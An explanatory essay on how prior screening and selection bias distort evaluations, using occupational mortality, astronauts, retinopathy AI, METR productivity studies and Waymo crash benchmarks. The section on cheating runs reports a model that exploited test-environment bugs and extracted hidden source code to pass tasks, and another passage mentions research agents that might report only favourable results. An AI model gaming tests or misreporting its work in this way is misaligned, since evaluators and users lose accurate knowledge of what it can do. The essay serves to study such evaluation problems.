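# Selection bias in evaluating AI systems tested on screened populations

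## How prior screening distorts a comparison

Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of being included in a study is related to the outcome the study measures. It matters for AI systems because hardly any test result covers all the systems, users and tasks of interest. Developers discard versions of a model before outsiders see them, volunteers drop out, and engineers remove awkward tasks, so the score is based only on what is left. Nineteenth-century epidemiologists had the same problem when they tried to find out which jobs were killing people, and their version is the easiest to follow in numbers.

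Suppose that 80 per cent of a population have a yearly death rate of 2 per 1,000, and the other 20 per cent are already ill and have a rate of 42 per 1,000. The average is 10 per 1,000. An employer hires 10,000 people from this population after a medical examination that turns away everyone who is ill. The work doubles their risk, from 2 to 4 per 1,000, so 40 of them die in a year. Among 10,000 people from the general population, 100 would die, so the ratio of the workers' death rate to the general rate is 0.4 and the job looks protective. Among 10,000 equally healthy people who don't do this work, 20 would die, and the ratio compared with them is 2.

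Both calculations are correct. The examination cut the death rate to a fifth and the job doubled it, so the ratio is 0.2 times 2, or 0.4. The job would have to multiply the risk more than fivefold before a comparison with the general population showed any harm. More data would not help. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With ten million workers, the ratio would still be 0.4, but the margin of error would be smaller.

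Screening is any step, before or during a test, that decides which systems, people, tasks or records count towards the result. The screened population is what remains afterwards, which in this example is the people who passed the examination. The target conditions are the tasks, users, surroundings and degree of supervision that a system will have when it is used.

The screened workers die at a rate of 4 per 1,000, which is lower than the national average, but the job does not protect them, and not everyone who took it would face the same rate. If the employer dropped the examination and hired at random, and the job doubled everybody's risk, the death rate would be 20 per 1,000, five times what the company's records show. That figure assumes that the work raises the risk for ill people by the same proportion as for healthy people, and the company has no data on this because it never hired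 anyone who was ill.

Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, distinguish estimates that are wrong about the effect in the selected group from estimates that are right about that group but wrong about the general population. They also point out that the intervention being studied may change who is in the group. In their example, a company gives employees more control over their hours to reduce sick days, and studies its current staff. But the programme may also persuade people with chronic illnesses to stay on. The programme could then appear to fail, because average sick days could rise even though every employee took fewer.

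### High-risk cases drop out

The medical examination in the example removed the people most likely to die. When such removal happens over time and only those who remain can be counted, it is usually called survivorship bias. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald used the damage on returning planes to estimate how vulnerable each part of an aircraft was. Few holes in a part could mean that the enemy seldom hit it, or that planes hit there did not come back.

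The best-documented case is the healthy worker effect, the lower mortality of employed people compared with the general population. It arises because employers tend to hire healthy people, and people who fall ill tend to leave. In *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011) measured it in Danish electricians, because the trade has no generally acknowledged occupational disease. A fair comparison should therefore give a mortality ratio close to 1, so the distance from 1 roughly measures the bias.

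The study used Denmark's registers to follow every man aged 26 to 56 between 1984 and 1992. It recorded whether each man worked as an electrician in a starting year and again two years later, what happened to him in between (sick leave, incapacity benefit, unemployment), and whether he died in the year after that. After adjustment for age and calendar year, men who were electricians at both points died at 0.60 times the rate of men who were electricians at neither. People cite the study for this 40% lower mortality. Men who were electricians at the start but not two years later died at 1.90 times the rate of men who were electricians at neither point.

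The registers also show the sorting as it happened. Electricians who spent more than 91 days of the middle year on sick leave had almost 16 times the death rate of those still at work, and their odds of being back in the trade a year later were about a tenth as high. The sickest men stopped being classified as electricians shortly before they died, so their deaths were counted under another category.

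The table shows what happened to the 0.60 when Thygesen and colleagues changed the basis of comparison. All figures are for men who were electricians at both points.

| Comparison group | Adjusted for age and calendar year | Adjusted for sick leave, benefits and unemployment as well |
|---|---|---|
| General male population | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Construction industry | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Carpenters and bricklayers | 1.06 | 1.24 |

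They also tried a time lag, ignoring recent employment and linking deaths only to work done some years before. A man who is working this year is probably not dying this year, whereas work he did several years ago is weaker evidence of his health now. They applied the lag to the adjusted figure of 0.77, not to 0.60. A one-year lag raised it to 0.83 and a three-year lag to 0.92, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. Lags of five and seven years made little further difference.

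Thygesen and colleagues conclude that a suitable reference group and a time lag minimise the bias, and the table mostly supports this. But its last figure shows 24% higher mortality among electricians than among carpenters and bricklayers after all the adjustments, and the confidence interval (1.04 to 1.48) excludes equality. The same 196 deaths among electricians look like a large advantage or a modest disadvantage, depending on the comparison group. Leaving out everyone who was not employed did not work as a remedy, and neither did a reweighting method designed for this problem. The researchers also attribute the whole shortfall to the healthy worker effect, while acknowledging that income and habits may account for part of it.

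Researchers disagree about whether to call the healthy worker effect confounding or selection bias. Thygesen and colleagues prefer "confounding" because health influences both who works and who dies, and the registers lost nobody to follow-up. The distinction matters in practice because an analyst with good health records can adjust for a difference in health but cannot recover unrecorded outcomes by adjustment.

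A South Korean study found a pattern much like the invented example. *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) studied 93,918 medical workers who handled diagnostic radiation. The men died at 0.44 times the national rate. But when the researchers compared men with more and less exposure, and corrected for the tendency of unhealthy workers to leave, exposure was associated with a hazard ratio for death (a comparison of death rates at each moment) of 2.55. The standard method, which does not handle that departure properly, gave 1.26. For women, the correction lowered the estimate from 2.12 to 0.72, with very wide margins of error. The men's low death rate is therefore not good evidence that the exposure was safe, and the women's result is a reason not to assume which way a correction will move an estimate.

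Screening also removes only the risks it tests for. *Changes over time in the "healthy soldier effect"* (Waller and McGuire, 2011) followed Australian servicemen for decades. In their first ten years after returning, Regular Army veterans of the Vietnam War died of circulatory disease at 0.66 times the population rate, as expected of men who had passed a medical. But they died of external causes, such as car crashes, at 1.27 times the population rate. Their death rate from all causes was 0.96 times the population's, close enough to 1 to hide both differences. The advantage from screening can also last. Among conscripts who served only in Australia, mortality was 0.58 times the population's in the first decade and still 0.68 times after thirty years. A fair comparison group is harder to find for people who were screened more strictly, such as astronauts.

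### Berkson's paradox

Screening can also create a correlation between two unrelated traits. Suppose 100 children apply to a school. Half are good at sport and half are good at their studies, independently, so 25 are good at both, 25 only at sport, 25 only at their studies, and 25 at neither. The school admits everyone who is good at at least one. Half of the 50 admitted athletes are good students, but so are all 25 of the other admitted children, because the school would have rejected them otherwise. A visitor who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that sport harms learning.

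This is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Epidemiologists also call it collider bias, because two causes "collide" in the variable that determines who is included. It has misled researchers. A professor named Henschen claimed from autopsies that people with cancer were less likely to have arteriosclerosis. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recounts how its author and a physician, Willem van der Linden, used a small numerical example to show that the pattern could appear even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living. Everyone autopsied has died of something, so those who did not die of one disease are more likely to have had another.

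*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example from the early pandemic in which only two groups are tested: health workers, whatever their symptoms, and members of the public who are ill enough for hospital. In the test records, health workers will have milder disease than everyone else, so their work will seem to protect them, even if heavier exposure to the virus makes them sicker. The paper also describes data from a symptom-tracking app. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a blood-pressure drug, were about twice as likely to report an infection, but among users who had been tested, the association disappeared or slightly reversed. The researchers who analysed the data found that uneven participation was enough to explain the link.

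This mechanism can lead to a conclusion that is wrong even about the people in the sample. The school's athletes are weaker students on average than their classmates, but no individual child would learn more by giving up football. The same could happen with AI models. If a company released every model that was either very useful or very cautious and scrapped the rest, the more useful of its released models would tend to be less cautious, even if there was no such pattern among all the models it had trained.

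### Regression to the mean

An extreme score tends to be followed by a less extreme one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with a very high midterm mark, who will on average score somewhat lower on the final exam without having become less able. The midterm mark reflected both ability and luck, and the luck does not carry over. If the two exams have the same average and the same spread, the expected final mark is the average plus r times the student's midterm lead over the average, where r is the correlation between the exams. With an average of 60 and a correlation of 0.8, a student who got 90 on the midterm has an expected final mark of 84.

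Picking the top scorer turns chance error in the scores into bias, because it selects for good luck as well as ability. Suppose twenty AI systems are equally good and each would solve half of all possible tasks. If each is tested on its own random set of 100 tasks, the top score will be about 59 on average. If the system with that score is retested on 100 new tasks, it will score about 50.

Public rankings of language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, when 173 models had scores on it. Two models shared the lead with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets from the 500 tasks, ranked the models again, and estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the top score, which makes 78.3% the better estimate. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and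 7 of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points attributed to luck.

Researchers split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and a correction for luck in the draw of tasks reduced this to 0.73. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the error in a published ranking would be smaller than 2.38 points. The correction does not remove any advantage a model gains when its developers tune it to the benchmark.

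Choosing the worst cases can create a false appearance of improvement, because extreme results tend to be followed by more average ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, people easily mistake this regression to the mean for the success of a programme. A clinic that enrols patients on the day of their highest blood pressure will usually see it fall, even if the treatment does nothing. Similarly, if developers select the tasks on which a model did worst, apply a fix and run those tasks again, the scores can rise even if the fix had no effect.

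### What can be screened in an AI evaluation

Any of these mechanisms can act at four places in a test of an AI system.

- The system: developers may test many versions and show only one, whether they pick among finished variants or among checkpoints (saved versions from training) that happened to pass. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best, according to Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how private testing of this kind inflates rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.
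- The people taking part: those who rate or use the system may differ from those who will rely on it. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of busy physicians, who may rate complex answers less often than medical students with more time.
- The tasks or conditions: evaluators may leave out the cases, surroundings or kinds of user that the system will meet later. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) counts test conditions that do not represent real use among the common reasons why evaluations fail.
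- The recorded outcomes: some results never enter the record, as when a supervisor blocks an action and nobody learns how it would have ended. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) raises the question for AI systems that carry out research on their own, which might try several methods on the test data and report only the most favourable result.

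## Finding out what was screened before the result

A published score usually comes with a count of the cases that reached the end of the study, such as 800 tasks or 3,392 eyes. To judge the score, a reader also needs to know how many cases there were at the start and what happened to the rest. Finding this out takes four steps.

1. List every stage between the full pool (everyone and everything the claim is about) and the published number.
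2. Write down how many cases dropped out at each stage. Count people, tasks and runs separately, because a study can keep all its participants and still lose half their tasks.
3. Ask whether the reason for each loss has anything to do with the outcome.
4. Predict whether the missing cases would have raised or lowered the score.

The last two steps rest on a small piece of arithmetic. For any score that is an average over cases:

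published score − full score = share of cases lost × (average of the counted cases − average of the lost cases)

Lost cases bias the published score only if they would have scored differently from the counted ones. The score is too high if they would have scored worse and too low if better. The share of cases lost limits how large the error can be. Suppose 3% of the photographs in a test are lost and a tool reads 95% of the rest correctly. Even if it would have misread every lost photograph, its score on the full set would be about 92%. The same loss matters more when failures are rare. If an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own) fails in 1% of the counted runs and 3% of all runs are missing, its true failure rate could be almost 4%.

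*SkillJuror* (2026), a study of how the layout of an agent's written instructions affects its work, gives an unusually clear account of its screening. The researchers dropped six of their 88 tasks before the main runs. The agent attempted each of the remaining 82 five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,230 runs. An appendix lists the exclusions with reasons. One task needed login details for an outside speech-recognition service, which probably has no bearing on how instructions affect an agent. Another had a baseline version of more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), which would have dominated the cost estimates. The second reason is tied to the outcome, because without the task the baseline layout looks cheaper than it would on the full set, so any saving from a different layout probably looks smaller. Removing the task may still have been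 sensible, and readers can allow for the effect because the paper reports the removal.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Sometimes nobody can fill in step 2, because the missing cases left no record. This happened to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, when it studied whether AI makes programmers faster.

METR ran its original experiment between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the design. Each developer listed real jobs from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI, and they reported how long it took. Jobs took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

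*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong with a new experiment that METR started in August 2025. The experiment covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and 47 were new. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, and METR considers the data an unreliable signal. Some posts nevertheless presented the 18% figure as a new finding of a productivity boost, and Bowley (2026) warned readers about them in *METR's developer productivity research*.

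METR believes that its estimates are too low, and recruitment helps explain why. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the experiment missed the people who expected the most from AI. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse, because the money partly compensated developers for giving up AI on half their tasks.

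METR's (2026) study lost tasks when the participants chose what to submit. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. These percentages refer to developers, not tasks. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks that only a minority of tasks are missing, but it has no list of them.

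The coin flip could not correct for these losses because developers had already held the tasks back. Randomisation makes the AI and no-AI groups alike only among the tasks that developers submitted. METR also lost some tasks after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI was too short, which again hides some of AI's benefit.

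All these losses lower the estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the submitted tasks make up three-quarters of the work, measured in hours without AI, and take 4% less time with it, while the withheld quarter would take 50% less. The saving across all the work would be 15.5%, almost four times the 4% found in the experiment. METR therefore calls its estimate a likely lower bound. Screening made AI look worse here than it probably is, unlike the medical examination in the earlier example, which made a dangerous job look safe.

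It is harder to say how much worse. The developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, and such expectations can be badly wrong. In the early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Data from the later experiment suggest that their forecasts are somewhat informative. The estimated speed-up is 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, against 5% on the other tasks. For the developer who gained most, it is 25%. The estimate for the whole sample is 6%, rising to about 20% if half of the work is missing and that half resembles the most accelerated part of the rest. These are point estimates without margins of error, and the 20% estimate uses assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

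An experiment of this kind also can't establish how often AI helps. Each task was done only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the 246 tasks of the early-2025 experiment and found that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of them or as many as 82%. Even the average slowdown was 19% or 24%, depending on how he summarised the times.

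*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* excludes the 57-developer data because of the selective submission and the unreliable time reports. That is reasonable for a study that needs a precise figure, but a biased estimate is still somewhat useful to a reader who knows the direction of the bias. These results are weak evidence that the 19% slowdown no longer held in late 2025.

METR has since tried a design that gives participants no choice of task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could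 not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But METR chose the task itself, so the result covers only one kind of work, and it compares the two models with each other rather than with unaided work.

### Photographs that nobody could read

Studies of medical AI often publish a count for every stage, so they are useful for practising the procedure. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, caused by diabetes, that can lead to blindness. AI tools look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Some photographs are too dark or blurred to read. Researchers call these ungradable and commonly exclude them before calculating the tool's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears).

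It matters why a photograph is unreadable, because the cause may be bad lighting, which can affect any patient, or a condition of the patient's own eye, such as a cataract. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested an AI tool in a public clinic in India, where human graders could not read 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. A study that drops such eyes tests the tool on a group with clearer eyes than the clinic's patients as a whole.

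This is one cause of spectrum bias, the error that arises when a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the mix of patients and the study's mix differs from the clinic's. Suppose a tool catches 98% of advanced cases and 70% of early ones. Its sensitivity will be 84% in a study where half of the ill patients have advanced disease, but about 73% in a screening programme where only a tenth do. Accuracy looks highest in studies that compare only very sick people with perfectly healthy ones.

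Google's retinopathy tool is the best-known example of the gap between a controlled test and a clinic. Researchers validated it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed its use in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed nurses. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients as fast as they could in poor light, and the tool rejected over a fifth of the images. The clinics told those patients to come back another day, which was difficult for some. Retinal Physician's review *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected in Thailand. The validation set contained no such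 photographs, so its results could not have predicted what would happen to these patients.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed patients as they came in. It kept 7,651 of the 7,940 people it screened, and the tool was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. The programme's rule was to refer patients with ungradable images, just as it referred those with signs of disease.

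Image rejection rates vary widely between clinics. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* reports on a Chinese screening programme that began in late 2024 with 1,847 patients. Of these, 99 did not complete the photographs, and the researchers dropped 104 of the remaining 3,496 eyes (3%) for poor image quality, which left 3,392. MDedge reported on a study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics used a trained eye photographer, while the primary care sites relied on medical assistants.

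The trial that led to the first regulatory clearance of a retinopathy tool, in 2018, reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Retinal Physician. To illustrate how the rate of ungradable photographs affects a score, the table below applies those two figures to the readable photographs and takes the rates of ungradable ones from the other studies. The results don't describe any real tool, and they assume that disease is equally common in patients with and without a readable photograph.

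| Ungradable photographs | Ill patients caught if ungradable counts as missed | Ill patients caught if ungradable means referral | Healthy patients cleared if ungradable means referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 87.2% | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 3% (Chinese programme) | 84.6% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| 14.5% (specialty clinics) | 74.6% | 89.1% | 77.5% |
| 42.5% (primary care) | 50.1% | 92.6% | 52.2% |

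The right column depends on what the clinic does with patients whose photographs can't be graded. If it tells them to come back and they don't, the tool has missed any who have disease and, at the primary care rate, finds only half of all people with disease. If the clinic refers them all, the tool misses very few people with disease, but almost half of the healthy patients are sent to a specialist. A score based only on gradable photographs doesn't show either problem.

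A study that excludes very few images can still have strict screening. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, a test of a commercial tool called EyeArt, kept 1,992 of 1,996 photographs, and four missing images cannot change the score much. But the photographers used the same model of camera in identical lighting, and a clinic without those conditions may have to exclude many more. The small number of exclusions makes the result trustworthy for places that work the same way.

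The largest group of exclusions may also have a cause other than blur. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study of EyeArt in Oslo, began with 153 patients and excluded 25 because the hospital had photographed them with a wide-field camera whose images the software could not analyse. It excluded only seven eyes for poor quality or missing data. A clinic that owned only that wide-field camera could not use the tool at all. Losing those 25 patients would hardly affect the estimate of accuracy if the hospital chose the camera for convenience, but the estimate would be too high if doctors chose it for difficult eyes.

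A very low rejection rate can also be a problem. The tool in the Indian study graded 682 of the 686 eyes, including 46 of the 50 that the human graders could not read. Because those 46 had no human grade, nobody could tell whether the tool had graded them correctly. Measured against the human grades, its sensitivity was 78.9% for disease serious enough to need referral and only 26.5% for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

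### Runs in which the model cheated

With AI agents, the cases most at risk of being screened out are often single runs. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains how it is estimated. METR runs models on 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a human time and a program that scores the answer. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

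In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs with cheating.

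| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

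Discarding the runs in which a model tried to cheat is also a filter, though it seems neutral. For example, a model might attempt a long task ten times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 20% if the six count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 50% if an analyst discards them, since two of the remaining four runs succeeded. The 50% figure is right only if the model would have solved the task honestly in half of the six discarded runs. A model that cheats mostly when it is stuck would have done worse than that, so its published score would be too high.

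The filter also removes a whole task when every run on it involves cheating. METR found that discarding these runs left no data for several long tasks that determine where the curve falls. This is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the runs as failures also assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low as a measure of ability. The standard method makes more sense for measuring how often someone who gives Sol a task will get legitimate work back, because an answer obtained by cheating is no use to them. But METR can only mark down cheating that it detects, so any run in which Sol cheated unnoticed still counts as a success and raises the estimate.

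METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Those scores came through the developer, which adds a stage to the list. Publication adds another, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review as a check for confidential material. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

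Other filters affect every time horizon, whether or not the model cheats. METR bases a task's human time on the people who succeeded at it. When ErnestScribbler (2026) also accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out makes hard tasks seem quicker for people than they are, so the models look less capable. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%, presumably because the error affects old and new models alike.

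The choice of tasks probably works in the opposite direction. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR uses only tasks a program can score, which tends to exclude open-ended work and questions of judgement. METR acknowledges that real work differs in this way. It also rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. If models cope worse with messy work, as seems likely, a horizon measured on tidy tasks is too long for an ordinary job.

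The table lists the filters from these cases, each with a question that helps to predict its effect. It also gives the direction of the effect to expect when the answer is yes.

| Filter | Question to ask | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| People decline to take part | Did those who expected most from AI stay away? | AI looks less useful |
| Participants hold tasks back | Are these the tasks on which AI helps most? | AI looks less useful |
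| Researchers drop unreadable cases | Will the system meet such cases in use? | AI looks more accurate |
| Researchers discard cheating runs | Does the model cheat mostly when it is stuck? | AI looks more capable |
| Human times leave out failed attempts | Did many people fail at the hard tasks? | AI looks less capable |
| Testers use only tasks that a program can score | Is much of the real work open-ended? | AI looks more capable |

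## Choosing a fair comparison group

Once readers know which cases a study lost, they need to decide what to compare the remaining ones with. The Danish electricians' trade seemed to be an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the comparison group.

The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because the same crash record could look excellent next to the average driver's but mediocre next to a bus's. A city that is about to license driverless taxis and wants to know whether its streets will become safer needs to compare the taxis with everyone who drives there now, including people who are drunk or half asleep. An engineer who wants to know how well the software drives needs an equally screened group, such as sober professional drivers on the same streets at the same hours. A passenger who could take a bus or a human-driven taxi needs a comparison with the best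 available alternative.

### Astronauts

NASA's medical criteria for astronauts are stricter than those for almost any other job, and astronauts have their own fitness trainers and doctors while they work there. Spaceflight may still harm them, because radiation can cause cancer and perhaps heart disease. To measure that harm, a researcher would have to know how long the same people would have lived if they had never gone to space.

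Elgart, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Radiation Exposure and Mortality from Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer*, followed the 73 astronauts NASA selected between 1959 and 1969, all of them white men. By February 2017, 34 had died. The table compares their deaths with the number expected among 73 US white men of the same ages in the same years.

| Cause of death | Astronauts | Expected | Ratio |
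|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 34 | 58.0 | 0.59 |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 7 | 21.1 | 0.33 |
| Cancer | 7 | 16.5 | 0.43 |
| Accidents | 12 | 2.2 | 5.36 |

Eight of the twelve fatal accidents were connected with NASA, so the job clearly carried a risk of fatal accidents. As with the Australian veterans, the doctors had screened for illness, and such screening does not prevent crashes.

A life insurer could use these ratios directly, since it needs to know how long astronauts live, not why. They are much less useful for judging whether radiation is harmful, because a low ratio can hide harm, as it did for the workers who had passed a medical examination. If the same men would have died of cancer at 0.3 times the national rate had they stayed on the ground, a ratio of 0.43 would mean that their work had raised their risk by over 40%.

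An earlier report claimed that the Apollo astronauts who went to the moon were unusually likely to die of heart disease. Elgart and colleagues reject the claim because the report compared shares of deaths rather than death rates. Shares have to add up to 100%, so in a group that rarely dies of other diseases, heart disease can account for a larger share of deaths even if it kills fewer people than usual.

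Professional athletes are a closer match for astronauts, because both groups are much fitter than average. Cortés-Sánchez, Callant and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer Studies under Space Conditions*, report that a comparison with athletes did not support the idea that exposures in space had raised astronauts' mortality. This is better evidence about spaceflight than the national comparison, because a moderate harm would be easier to detect. But sports teams and NASA select for different things. Nearly 85% of astronauts have a postgraduate degree, and well-educated people tend to live longer. Some sports also carry risks, such as repeated blows to the head. If their sport shortened the athletes' lives, astronauts could have similar mortality even if spaceflight had harmed them.

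Researchers have also compared astronauts with civil servants at NASA's Johnson Space Center, who have the same employer but did not have to pass the astronauts' medical. Another comparison group is cosmonauts, who did pass a strict medical. But they also went into space, so any harm common to both groups would not show up in the comparison.

Astronauts who have flown could be compared with people who completed the training but never flew, since both groups passed the same medical and had the same doctors, but the second group is very small. Reynolds, Day and Kanikkannan (2023) assessed this comparison in *Viability of internal comparisons for epidemiological research in the US astronaut corps*. Of 348 trained astronauts, 39 had not completed a flight. Twenty of those were still waiting for one, and ten had died on or before their first, nine of them in accidents. That left nine people who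 had retired without flying, to compare with 309 who had flown.

The nine also differed in background from the astronauts who flew. Seven had doctorates, compared with about a third of those who flew, and on average the nine had entered the study nine years earlier. Reynolds and colleagues tried to make the groups more similar by weighting some astronauts more heavily than others. One common weighting method made most of the differences larger. Another balanced five of the seven characteristics, but education still differed, and the weighted sample was equivalent to data from only about 15 people.

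Even a larger group might not have helped. Astronauts may leave before flying because of a family situation, another career, or a minor health problem that grounds them. If health was often the reason, a healthy worker effect within the astronaut corps would make spaceflight look safer than it is. Reynolds and colleagues conclude that astronauts who never flew are not a valid comparison group for long-term disease.

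Elgart and colleagues made a different internal comparison, between men who had received more radiation in space and men who had received less. They consider this the best approach, and it removes the difference in medical selection. They found no significant link between dose and death. If anything, men with higher doses died less often, though part of that pattern may be reverse causation. Eleven of the twelve men who died in accidents were among the 33 with the lowest doses, probably because men who died early had flown little.

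The study was also far too small. If radiation is as harmful as earlier research suggests, the study had less than a 6% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). A test of this kind gives a false alarm 5% of the time even if radiation is harmless, so a positive result was almost equally likely either way. The men's doses from space were also low, with a median of 2 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with an average of 25 from medical examinations. Elgart and colleagues calculate that a reliable answer at the expected level of risk would require over 170,000 cancer deaths, and only seven of the men had died of cancer.

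None of these comparisons can establish the risk for a traveller who could not have passed NASA's medical, because even a perfect comparison group would show only how spaceflight affected people who had passed it. A heart condition that would have kept someone out of the astronaut corps might make the same flight much more dangerous, and the records include no such people. The early astronauts also each spent no more than about three months in space, so their deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a voyage to Mars, even for someone in perfect health.

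### How Waymo builds a human benchmark

Driverless cars are a better case than astronauts in one way, because the data are plentiful. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault and crashes that hurt only people outside the Waymo car.

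Nobody can look up the figure of 3.77. Waymo constructs it from police records and traffic counts, and each step changes the answer.

A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two private cars collide, the police record one crash, but both cars' miles count toward the total mileage. US police record about 1.9 crashes and about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's own record counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make the company look about 70% worse than it should.

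Waymo then restricts the human data to the counties where its cars operate, because crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's.

Within those counties, Waymo compares its cars only with passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, fatal crashes are 2.3 times as frequent on surface streets as on freeways. Including freeways would have lowered the human rate and made Waymo's cars look worse by comparison.

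The next adjustment is for crashes that people never report. Federal rules require Waymo to report any crash with an alleged injury, whereas US road-safety officials estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. Correcting for this means dividing the police-recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This large correction relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark instead of 82% fewer. Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and that comparison includes no such correction, so the result does not depend on the estimate of unreported crashes.

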